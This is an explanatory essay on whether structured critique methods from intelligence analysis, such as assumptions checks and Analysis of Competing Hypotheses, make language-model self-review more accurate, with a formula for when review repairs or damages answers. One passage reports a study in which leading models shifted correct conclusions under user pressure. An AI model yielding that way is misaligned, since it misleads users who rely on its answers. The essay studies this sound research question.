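# Whether structured critique protocols make AI self-review more reliable

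## Structured critique in intelligence work and in language models

A structured critique protocol is a fixed set of steps or questions for finding faults in a judgment before anyone accepts it. Intelligence agencies have trained analysts in such protocols for decades. Developers now write similar ones into the instructions they give to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hoping that a model will catch its own mistakes before a user does. Some developers copy the agencies' named methods step for step. The agencies' experience is therefore relevant, but there is less evidence that the methods helped them than the methods' reputation suggests.

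### The techniques and their families

Intelligence agencies use the term structured analytic technique (SAT) for a written, step-by-step method that helps analysts make their reasoning explicit and challenge it. The CIA's unclassified guide *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) covers twelve SATs in three groups.

Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments explicit. In a key assumptions check, for example, analysts list what has to be true for their conclusion to hold, then review the evidence for and against each item. Contrarian techniques challenge the current view. The simplest is devil's advocacy, in which a manager assigns someone to argue against the favoured view, whatever that person believes. Imaginative techniques help analysts find possibilities nobody has considered. For example, a group might sketch several alternative futures for a country and work out what would lead to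 each.

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a diagnostic technique, is the SAT that comes up most often in debates about whether SATs work. Analysts rate how consistent each item of evidence is with every hypothesis, then prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Not every SAT is a critique protocol. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) has chapters on sorting, timelines and link charts, which organise material without challenging any conclusion.

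### Why the agencies took them up

Two failures, the attacks of September 2001 and the misjudgement of Iraq's weapons, did most to push American intelligence towards structured critique. A later study of analysis by RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the US government, pointed out that inquiries into the attacks dealt mainly with relations between the CIA and the FBI and with how the FBI did its job. In the case of Iraq, American analysts had judged that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons of mass destruction. The invasion of 2003 followed, and the weapons were not there. The commission that investigated blamed analysts who were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". Its chapter *Analysis* described the analyst's job as separating the known from the unknown and from mere opinion, and giving reasons.

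The U.S. *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* required the new Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out "alternative analysis", also known as red-team analysis, where appropriate. The director also had to appoint a reviewer to check whether finished reports drew on all available sources, expressed their uncertainty properly, kept assumptions apart from intelligence and included alternative analyses. The act did not prescribe a particular technique or require the reviewer to check whether the reports' judgments came true.

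In theory, structured analytic techniques (SATs) reduce bias, meaning error that consistently leans one way rather than scattering. Confirmation bias is seeking or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes. Anchoring is staying too close to a first estimate. Mirror imaging is assuming that foreign leaders think as we do, and groupthink is drifting towards consensus as group members stop voicing doubts. An analyst who works by intuition can fall into any of these without noticing. Writing down the evidence, assumptions and rival explanations is supposed to make the bias visible, first to the analyst and then to colleagues. The head of Australia's National Intelligence Academy, writing for the APS Academy, describes SATs as tools for slowing thought down, which gives analysts a better chance of mitigating their biases but not of eliminating them.

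The Defense Intelligence Agency was less guarded, calling its techniques, when combined with critical thinking, the best first line of defence against common biases. It told trainees that the more techniques they used, the more confidence they would have in their assessments. That is probably true, but it is good advice only if their judgments improve at the same pace as their confidence. If they don't, the extra techniques damage the analyst's calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. When a well-calibrated analyst gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them occur.

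### What RAND found, and what it could not find

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a RAND study completed in 2016, found that the agencies had made little effort to find out whether the techniques worked. The researchers interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in method in 2014. None of the agencies routinely measured how often analysts used SATs or how the techniques affected the quality of their work. Agencies did grade samples of finished reports, but the graders did not look at SAT use or try to score accuracy.

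Outside evidence was old and mixed. In a pair of experiments from 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one and did little in the other. The case for structured analytic techniques (SATs) rested instead on what Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote the leading handbook, called face validity. A technique has face validity if it was designed to avoid a proven problem in human thinking and appears to succeed. This standard doesn't require testing whether the technique works. Many analysts found the techniques too slow for work on short deadlines. Advocates replied that time spent early saves time in editing and coordination.

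Artner and colleagues then read 63 intelligence products and found some use of a SAT in 18. These were six of 29 long CIA assessments from two weeks of July 2014, four of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, and eight of 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013. Two of the council's four had only a box or an appendix. The low count at the CIA is striking because the researchers had picked that agency for its particular emphasis on structured techniques.

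The papers with SATs considered a broader range of outcomes, while those without them tended to offer a single forecast in which present trends continued. The reviewers also rated the SAT papers somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgments and explaining their logic. They singled out one CIA paper whose analysts had identified four assumptions beneath a widely shared view, weighed each, and asked what would follow if it were wrong. The two groups were similar on the remaining standards. Few papers in either group consistently described how reliable their sources were, and most of the scenario papers in the 2013 batch did not explain where their scenarios had come from.

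The study did not examine accuracy, and its finding about breadth is weaker than it sounds. Ten of the eighteen papers used alternative scenarios, and a paper made of several scenarios will almost by definition cover more outcomes than a paper with one forecast. Only a handful of the papers provide evidence about critique. One rested on an assumptions check and another on a Team A/Team B exercise, in which two groups argue for competing hypotheses. None displayed ACH or devil's advocacy.

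The review also has a selection problem, because analysts chose when to use a technique, and those who chose scenarios may already have doubted the single forecast. The reviewers could not grade blind, since identifying the technique was part of their task. All the papers with SATs dealt with open questions about the future, whereas researchers mostly test language models on factual puzzles with definite answers. The review was presented as a pilot to show how a larger one might go, and it is adequate for that purpose, but it is too weak to support a claim that SATs make analysis better.

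### How people teach and defend them now

Agencies across NATO have adopted SATs in different forms. Borg and Gustafson (2025), in *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations*, found that American courses treat SATs as separate tools, while European ones build them into a broader method closer to social science. European analysts who had SAT training from the start of their careers see more value in that method than an older generation does. Borg and Gustafson rightly complain that research on effectiveness often ignores such differences, since an experiment on one school's version of a technique may be weak evidence about another's. They conclude that collaborative and creative use of SATs strengthens analysis, based on the training of Norwegian specialists, feedback from Ukrainian officers and research inside British intelligence. Teachers and students are better placed to judge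 whether a course helped them think than whether it made their conclusions correct.

In a recent defence of structured techniques, *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson concedes that gains in accuracy may be modest or depend on context. He values the techniques for producing reasoning that a commander can inspect and an organisation can audit. He also suggests that a lack of structure may explain the failure to foresee the fall of Kabul in 2021, and that rigorous structure may explain why American and British analysts predicted the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when the French and Germans did not. But without a record of which teams used which techniques on which question, anyone can fit either outcome to the theory afterwards, and countries that differ in method also differ in the intelligence they collect.

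His better argument is that structure helps indirectly. A written assessment leaves a record that reviewers can compare with events, and that kind of feedback does improve forecasters. By this argument, structure helps over years, and only if somebody does the reviewing, which RAND found was missing.

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes adding probabilistic reasoning and more careful question design to address what SATs lack, while keeping the existing techniques.

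### From analysts to models

The complaint that SATs take too long has less force when a machine does the work. In *LLM SATs FTW*, a talk to security analysts, Roberts (2025) described the techniques as slow, hard to learn, use and teach, and best done in teams. To address this, he built three of them as small programs around a language model. The ACH program calls the model once for a list of hypotheses, again for evidence for and against each, and again for scores, then produces a spreadsheet for a person to review. *Before the Action* (2026), a test of how well models come up with hypotheses, implements such techniques as "skills", written procedures for a model to follow. The devil's advocacy skill has the model build the strongest opposing case by attacking the reliability of the evidence, its completeness and the reasoning. By October 2026, the wargaming site Turn Zero had published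 a catalogue of fifty techniques, *AI can run all 50 Structured Analytical Techniques* (2026), which argues that the scarce skill is now knowing which one to use.

However, a model can follow the form of a technique without delivering its benefit. Roberts showed the output of his key assumptions check on a report about North Korean IT workers who take jobs abroad under false identities. One entry in the model's list says the document "assumes" these workers use false identities and front companies to get into Western businesses, which is close to being the report's subject. An assumptions check is meant to find what the writers took for granted, but much of the sample reads like the report's own claims with "the document assumes that" in front.

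Roberts left the judging to a person, but in self-review the model examines its own output and decides whether to change it. This usually happens in a loop that starts with the model writing a draft. A program then gives the model the original question and the draft, and asks it to write a critique of any faults it finds. The model next receives the question, draft and critique, and either revises the draft or leaves it unchanged. The program can stop there or repeat the loop until the model finds no new faults or the budget runs out. For example, *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes a system for analysing simulations with several rounds of self-check and reflection. In the simplest version of the loop, the same model performs every step and receives nothing from outside, so it reviews the draft with the same knowledge it had when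 it wrote it.

During the critique, a model may miss a real fault or object to something that is correct (a false alarm). During the revision, it may ignore a good objection or follow a bad one. The last of these is a concern because *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), a study of fourteen leading models, found that those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most likely to shift it under pressure in one direction. Pressure from a user is not the same as an objection the model wrote itself, but a model that yields to one may well yield to the other.

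### One answer, four reviews

An invented case shows how much the wording of the critique step can vary. A bookshop moved its tills to the back of the shop on 1 January. Weekly sales fell from 500 books in December to 400 in January. A year earlier, with the tills still at the front, they had fallen from 450 to 360. The owner asks whether the move hurt sales, and the model's draft answer is that the new layout is putting customers off, because sales fell by 20 percent after the move. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because sales also fell by 20 percent the previous January.

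The simplest review is an open request such as "Check your answer and fix any mistakes." The model might redo the percentage, find it correct and repeat its answer of yes. The instruction doesn't direct the model to the figures it left out, though a good model may notice them anyway.

A checklist might include these questions: "Is the arithmetic right? Does the answer use every figure in the question? Does the conclusion follow?" The second question leads the reviewer to the unused figure, last year's sales, because whoever wrote the list foresaw this kind of mistake. Without that question, the draft could have passed.

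Probing questions, such as "What would sales have looked like if the move had made no difference?" and "What would change your mind?", leave more for the model to work out. To answer honestly, it has to find a comparison, and sales from the previous January are available. But it can also write a fluent paragraph about customer habits and keep its original answer of yes.

Or the developer can cast the model as a critic: "You are a retail consultant who thinks this answer is wrong. Make the strongest case against it." This prompt tells the model to attack the draft even if it is flawless. The model will probably focus on last year's fall, but it might also raise a false alarm by dividing by 400 instead of 500 and objecting that the drop was really 25 percent.

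### Better in what way?

One of these reviews could help the owner in several ways. It might make the answer more accurate, changing the verdict from "yes" to "these figures give no sign of it". It might improve calibration, so that a model that had sounded certain now gives appropriate odds. Calibration differs from accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The review might also add breadth, by raising the post-Christmas slump or a new competitor nearby. Or it might make the answer more transparent, so that the owner can see that the verdict depends on one comparison with last year, and can dispute it.

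These benefits can conflict. In 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described two experiments in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate, according to Artner and colleagues. Heuer and Pherson answered that agencies use scenarios to lay out possible futures, not to predict. That is a fair reply, but it means accuracy is no longer the reason for writing scenarios.

Whether structure improves any of the four depends on what it is compared with. In *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More*, Lee, Kang and Shin gave ten models murder mysteries to solve and found that a framework built from investigators' techniques consistently beat general-purpose strategies. That result concerns accuracy in identifying the culprit, compared with other ways of setting a model to work. A developer deciding whether to add a review step needs to compare the revised answer with the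 original draft. To learn whether the structure caused any improvement, the developer also needs a comparison with a bare "check your answer". Since every round of critique uses computing time, a third useful comparison is to spend the same time on several fresh answers and take the most common one. The analyst's equivalent of this last option is an extra afternoon with the evidence and no form to fill in.

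## When a review step raises accuracy and when it lowers it

Reviewing the bookshop answer involves four jobs. The model has to notice that something is wrong with the draft, find the error in the reasoning (the draft leaves out the previous January) and write a better answer. It also has to leave a draft alone when it is right, which is easy to forget because it looks like doing nothing.

A model can be good at recognising its errors and bad at repairing them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and tested each model on its own wrong answers. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 percent of them as wrong but repaired only 27 percent. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10 percent and repaired 29 percent, so it must have repaired many errors that it would not have flagged, presumably by solving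 the problems again.

Li also asked the models to locate each error, then gave them their answers as hints. The share of errors repaired fell from 26.8 to 15.5 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1 to 12.8 percent for Haiku. The third model, DeepSeek, repaired eight of 30 errors with hints and five without, although Li writes in the abstract that hints hurt every model. The hints were the models' own guesses, and a wrong guess can lead a model to change the wrong part. Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that models could correct mistakes when given the true location.

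Li's experiment sent only wrong answers to review, so it did not test whether a reviewer leaves correct answers unchanged, which often determines whether a review is worth having.

### How repairs and damage add up

Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right. The repair rate, *r*, is the share of wrong first answers that a review corrects. The damage rate, *h*, is the share of right first answers that a review makes wrong.

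After the review, right answers come from two places. Of the drafts that started right, a fraction 1 − *h* survive, which contributes *a*(1 − *h*). Of the drafts that started wrong, a fraction *r* become right, which contributes (1 − *a*)*r*. So:

new accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Subtracting the original accuracy leaves a change of (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*. That is positive only if

*r*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

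The right-hand side is the odds that a draft was correct before review. These odds are 1.5 to 1 at 60 percent accuracy and 9 to 1 at 90 percent.

Suppose a reviewer repairs 20 percent of wrong answers and damages 5 percent of right ones. If 60 of 100 drafts start out right, it repairs eight and damages three on average, raising accuracy to 65 percent. If 90 start out right, it repairs two and damages 4.5 on average, lowering accuracy to 87.5 percent. Review leaves accuracy unchanged when the initial accuracy is *r*/(*r* + *h*), where *r* is the share of wrong answers repaired and *h* is the share of right answers damaged. For this reviewer, that is 80 percent, so review raises accuracy below that level and lowers it above.

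When most answers are already right, a review step can lower accuracy by damaging only a small share of them. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition and notes that at 95 percent accuracy, a reviewer that damages more than one right answer in 19 cannot help even if it repairs every error. Real damage rates can exceed that. When Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, the revision broke 28 of them, or 7.8 percent. If that rate held for a batch in which 90 percent of programs passed, the model would have to fix 71 percent of the failing ones to break even.

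A better model may still benefit from reviewing its work, because it may also do less damage. Reitich stresses that the two rates depend on the instruction, the tasks and the scoring method as well as the model. A developer who changes any of these has to measure both rates again.

The formula extends to repeated rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if both rates stay constant, accuracy after *t* rounds is *U* − (1 − *r* − *h*)^*t* × (*U* − *a*), where *U* is the break-even point *r*/(*r* + *h*). With the reviewer above, accuracy moves towards 80 percent from either side, rising from 60 percent to 65, 68.8 and then 71.6, or falling from 90 percent to 87.5, 85.6 and then 84.2. A program that repeats the loop "until it is good enough" may therefore lower accuracy with each round.

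The paper reports that its predicted curves closely matched the measured ones across a range of models. But constant rates are a strong assumption, because errors that survive a first review are likely to be harder to correct. In Li's experiment, DeepSeek gained almost nothing after its first round, while GPT-3.5 kept improving through the third.

### From Self-Refine to the first doubts

Much of the early optimism about self-review came from Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), a single-model version of the loop described earlier. It improved results by about 20 percent on average across the tasks tested, but by much less in mathematics.

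Huang and colleagues tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without new information, tool results or any outside judgment of that answer. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 GSM8K problems at first, but only 183 after one round of review. When the researchers used the answer key to decide which answers to revise, the score rose from 191 to 195. Some earlier successes at self-correction had relied on an answer key in the same way.

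Reitich used these totals to work out how many answers the review could have corrected or made wrong. The net loss of eight means that it made eight more answers wrong than it corrected. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so it corrected between zero and nine and made between eight and 17 wrong. In the version with the answer key, the review could not make right answers wrong, so the gain of four means that it corrected exactly four.

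The missing detail affects how easily chance could explain the result. The published totals are consistent with GPT-4 damaging eight answers and repairing none, or with it damaging 17 and repairing nine. In the first case, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. In the second, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six.

The critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected their answers on general tasks using feedback they were prompted to generate themselves. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those with answers that break into parts. Self-correction worked better with reliable external feedback or large-scale training.

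### What the 2026 studies found

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which ran 29 open-weight models on three sets of questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Corr2Cause (whether some correlations support a causal claim). After answering, each model received the question again with its previous answer and an instruction to check it. Accuracy fell after this review in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

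Two of these settings show how much initial accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ each corrected 35 percent of their wrong answers. The 8B model made 19 percent of its right answers wrong, compared with only 5 percent for the 70B model, yet its accuracy rose 25.5 points while the 70B model's fell 1.1. The 8B model had started with only 17 percent right, so its 381 corrections far outnumbered the 44 answers it made wrong. The 70B model had started with 89 percent right, and it made 159 answers wrong while correcting 122.

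There is some reason to doubt the small model's gain. Seventeen percent is very low for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, and at least one of Zhang's GSM8K runs, with a different model, cut answers off at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. A second pass may have helped simply by giving the model more room to finish its answers.

Zhang also tested five review instructions on the same first answers, using 11 models and BoolQ. The instructions ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to change it. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral one, which asked for a quick check and no change unless the passage contradicted the answer, lowered it the least. Pressing the models to switch made more correct answers wrong than it corrected wrong ones. Writing "assume the answer is wrong" into a critique step is therefore risky, at least for simple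 questions about a text.

The most favourable results come from tasks where checking is much easier than solving. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on six benchmarks, including SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false to make a logical formula true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula line by line. Every model improved on SAT. Mistral Large went from 35 to 65 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 76 to 94 percent without changing any right answers to wrong ones.

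Review had worse results on the other question sets. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Haiku changed 12.75 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong. BBEH tasks that other language models rated as easier to verify tended to gain more from review (the ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain). Haiku also did worse after review in the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue about 99 percent of the time.

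Stav and colleagues report changes as shares of all questions, which makes damage look small when few drafts were right. On their multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Mistral got 9.5 percent right at first. Review then turned right answers wrong on 6 percent of all questions, nearly two thirds of those it had right, but its score still rose to 12.5 percent. If each question had five options, blind guessing would score 20 percent, so a model starting at 9.5 percent could improve by changing its answers at random. DeepSeek's rise from 13.5 to 20 percent on the same questions is statistically significant, but random switching could explain that too.

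In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) examined what happens when a model changes its answer. Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, between 53 and 94 percent of changed answers ended up wrong. The methods included self-review and debates among several copies of a model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 changed 22 percent of its answers when it reviewed them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash changed only 5 percent. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 66.5 to 64.5 percent after review.

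Nilayam and colleagues conclude from this that extra rounds of review cannot improve expected accuracy while most changes end up wrong. That doesn't follow, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy. A reviewer could get 90 percent of its changes wrong and still raise accuracy, provided it never changed a right answer. They also put the share of changes made to right answers at under 2 percent, which does not fit their result for GPT-4.1. A third of that model's changes ended in a right answer, which alone would have raised accuracy by more than seven points. Accuracy fell by two points instead, so roughly nine points' worth of right answers must have become wrong. A few answers that the scoring program could not read may account for part of that loss, but not most of it.

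Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran Self-Refine on newer models in *Beyond Output Critique*, applying one round to five puzzle and mathematics tasks. Average accuracy rose from 34 to 36 percent for GPT-4o, but fell from 73 to 70 percent for o3-mini and from 69 to 61 percent for DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason at length before they answer.

The table compares some of these results. Except in Zhang's rows, the rates are the published shares divided by the number of answers that were initially right or wrong. The rates for GPT-4.1 on GPQA are approximate. The fifth column gives the repair rate needed to cancel the damage.

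| Model and task | Right at first | Repair rate | Damage rate | Repair rate needed | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 (Wan and colleagues) | 17.4% | 33% | 65% | 14% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (Zhang) | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 4% | 43.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA Diamond (Nilayam and colleagues) | 66.5% | 22% | 14% | 28% | 64.5% |
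| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K (Zhang) | 79.5% | 48% | 4% | 16% | 86.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 85.8% | 21% | 1% | 9% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o, word sorting (Wan and colleagues) | 86.3% | 55% | 17% | 109% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 46% | 88.2% |

The two GPT-4o rows illustrate this best. In the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers, GPT-4o changed about two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones but still nearly doubled its score. In word sorting, it corrected a larger share of its errors and spoiled a far smaller share of its right answers, but its score would have fallen even if it had corrected every error. Review can still help when initial accuracy is high. Olmo improved on its initial 85.8 percent on BoolQ because it spoiled almost no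 right answers.

None of these studies covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026. On tasks that such models nearly always get right, the formula implies that a review step can lower accuracy by changing even a small share of correct answers to wrong ones.

### Errors that models miss in their own text

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it fails to use that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by putting an identical error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the error, for example that one plus one is three, and the model replies. In the other, the error is at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there.

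Tsui compares how often a model reaches the right answer after an error in its own reply with how often it does so after the same error in a user's message. The self-correction blind spot is one minus the ratio of the first rate to the second. For example, if the rates are 28 percent and 80 percent, the ratio is 0.35 and the blind spot is 65 percent. The average across 14 open-weight models that do not reason at length before answering was 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 percent.

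This is good evidence that where an error appears affects whether a model corrects it. It is much weaker evidence about how many real mistakes a model could catch, because the experimenter planted these errors, many of them on questions the model could easily have answered. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent. Tsui treats that as a lower bound, because a model that misses an error in both places may still have the knowledge to correct it. But the result suggests that changing the apparent author will not fix most wrong answers.

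The way the review takes place also matters. In the usual loop, a program pastes the draft into a new message and asks for a critique, so the model already receives its own text as outside input. The blind spot applies most directly to a model that is still in the middle of its reply. Chen, Su and Chiang (2026) found that relabelling a model's own text raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. The best label was an ordinary user message for logic problems and a label marking the text as memory for mathematics. Developers can try relabelling with little effort, but some of the tests used only 30 failed problems per model.

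An even simpler method is to add the word "Wait" after the error. In Tsui's tests, this reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. But every item contained an error, so the tests could not measure harm to correct answers. A word that made a model treat everything it had written as suspect would do very well on such a test, but might lead it to overturn right answers in ordinary use.

Models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or even a negative one, where a negative blind spot means that they corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Tsui attributes this to training data full of corrections. These models do much of their checking before they give an answer, which may be one reason the separate review step helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 so little. Stav and colleagues suggest something similar for Gemini Pro, whose gains were smaller than those of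 weaker models.

### Rules for accepting a revision

The simplest rule for a developer is to turn review on or off for a whole type of task. The developer runs the review on a sample of those tasks with known answers, estimates *a*, *r* and *h*, and turns it on only if (1 − *a*)*r* is larger than *ah*.

The sample has to resemble the real work. Reitich tried the rule on GSM8K problems grouped by number of sentences, with one model producing two answers and a second model choosing between them. Choosing looked worthwhile for problems of up to five sentences and harmful for longer ones, where the estimated repair rate was 4 percent and the damage rate 7.5 percent. Reitich picked sentence count after looking at six features of the same problems and labels the result exploratory, so it would be unwise to copy the five-sentence limit.

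If spoiling a right answer is *k* times as bad as leaving a wrong one unrepaired, the condition becomes *r*/*h* > *k* × *a*/(1 − *a*). At 60 percent accuracy, the reviewer with a repair rate of 20 percent and a damage rate of 5 percent helps when *k* is 1, but not when *k* is 3. Someone who reviews medical dosages might well set *k* higher than 3.

Zhang trained a small statistical model, called a gate, to decide for each first answer whether to request a revision. Its inputs included measures of the language model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while using the gate raised it to 86 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the gate scored only 0.6 points more than revising everything. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent,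 but with the gate it stayed at 56.1 percent.

Zhang used a selector to choose among three policies for each model and task: keep every first answer, accept every revision, or use the gate. The chosen policy was still less accurate than the first answers in 10 of the 82 settings. The successes are provisional because Zhang could not confirm that the gate was built and tested on separate questions in every setting.

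A model's confidence is a flawed basis for deciding when to revise, because whatever made a wrong answer look best to the model will usually make it look confident too. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a second signal inside the model, distinct from the probability of the words it chose, that predicted which errors the model could correct, while signals in its visible behaviour did not. A developer who can read a model's internal activity could use this signal to decide when to revise, but most people who use a commercial model have no such access.

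Another approach is to treat the first answer as the default. One of Zhang's instructions for arithmetic tells the model to act as a verifier and keep the previous answer unless it finds "a concrete arithmetic or constraint contradiction". The model must then write either KEEP or CHANGE, and the program replaces the answer only after a valid CHANGE. With OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K, this rule preserved every right answer but corrected no wrong ones, so the second pass used extra compute and left the score at 533 of 1,319.

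Letting a model choose between its draft and its revision adds another bias. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose among four candidate answers to each of 200 problems. With the original answer listed first, Qwen chose it 79 percent of the time. After Reitich shuffled the order, Qwen chose the original only 28 percent of the time, and still picked whichever answer came first in 67.5 percent of cases. A model that appears to favor its first draft may therefore just be choosing the first item on the list. Running the choice twice, with the order reversed the second time, and changing the answer only if both runs agree would expose some of this bias.

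### What a fair test of review needs

A test of a critique protocol needs to compare it with asking the same model again without any critique, give both methods the same computing budget, score the answers against the truth, and count both the wrong answers corrected and the correct answers made wrong. If any of these is missing, the test can show a gain that the critique did not cause.

Answering a question again can correct many wrong answers without any critique. Suppose a model gets each question right 60 percent of the time, purely by chance, and its "review" ignores the draft and answers afresh. The review will correct 60 percent of the wrong answers and spoil 40 percent of the right ones, so accuracy will stay at 60 percent. If the first attempt also had too little room, as may have happened in some of Zhang's GSM8K settings, a plain second attempt with more room would raise accuracy.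 Zhang's three policies do not include a plain second attempt, and Stav and colleagues leave comparisons with repeated sampling to future work.

In Wan and colleagues' method, the model restates the problem as a general template with its rules and variables, then solves it again without criticising its draft. This raised GPT-4o's average from 34 to 51 percent, compared with 36 percent for Self-Refine. The model still saw its draft, and the template gave it more than a simple retry would, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a second attempt. But it is possible that models gain more from a better second attempt than from finding fault with the first.

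For the same amount of computing, the right comparison for a review is the vote among fresh answers mentioned earlier. A draft, a critique and a revision take three calls to the model, enough for a vote among three answers. If a model gets yes-or-no questions right 60 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the vote will be right 64.8 percent of the time, almost exactly matching the earlier reviewer's improvement from 60 to 65 percent. Real errors are rarely independent, so votes usually gain less than this, but beating a single draft is still not enough to show that a review is worth three calls.

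*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compares two correction methods with a vote over ten samples. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Llama-70B initially got 45 percent right. One correction method and the vote both reached 58 percent, even though the method had information about which answers were wrong. The other method beat the vote on all six benchmarks with both smaller Llama models, but it had the same advantage.

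A test of self-review can overstate a model's ability if the model is told when its answers are wrong. On a question with four options, it can use that feedback to eliminate wrong choices and reach the right one by the fourth attempt without understanding the question. Such feedback is legitimate in a study of how well models correct errors once they know about them, but it is misleading to present the result as what a model can do unaided. The opposite mistake is to have the reviewing model grade its own revisions without checking them against the correct answers, so that a persuasive rewrite of a wrong answer counts as an improvement.

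Even seeing the right answer during review does not always help a model much. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, showed small models the right answer, asked them to write themselves a hint that did not reveal it, and had them try the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. The models retried only questions they had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall, and some of the gain may have come simply from having a second try.

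Leaving out right answers is more serious in a test of a complete review step. Starting from 90 percent accuracy, the reviewer that repairs 20 percent of errors and damages 5 percent of right answers would raise the score to 92 percent if the experimenter sent it only the wrong answers. If it reviewed everything, as it would have to in practice, the score would fall to 87.5 percent. Li's repair rates also leave out right answers. Li's figures for repeated review, in addition, take the best result reached in up to three rounds, but a user without the answer key would not know when to stop.

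Finally, the test has to be large enough to include a useful number of wrong answers. At 95 percent accuracy, 200 questions yield only ten, so each repair moves the repair rate by ten percentage points. Harder questions give the reviewer more wrong answers to repair, but they also lower *a*, which leaves fewer right answers for the review to damage. A review that raises accuracy in a test on hard questions may therefore lower it when used on easy ones.

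## Scoring evidence against rival hypotheses

In most of the reviews in the previous section, a model looked for faults in one answer. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the reviewer compares that answer with its rivals. This could have helped with the bookshop draft, which attributed the drop in sales to the new layout and didn't mention that sales might fall every January. ACH is one of the few SATs that researchers have tested in controlled trials, most of which found no benefit.

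### The eight steps

Richards Heuer devised ACH at the CIA. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested a version with eight steps:

1. Think of every hypothesis that could be true.
2. List the evidence that matters.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
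4. Remove the items that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings in each column and draw a tentative conclusion.
6. Check whether a different reading of a few critical items would change the conclusion.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine it.

Ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst finishes each row before starting the next. Heuer chose this order because he thought analysts who start from a favourite hypothesis look for support for it.

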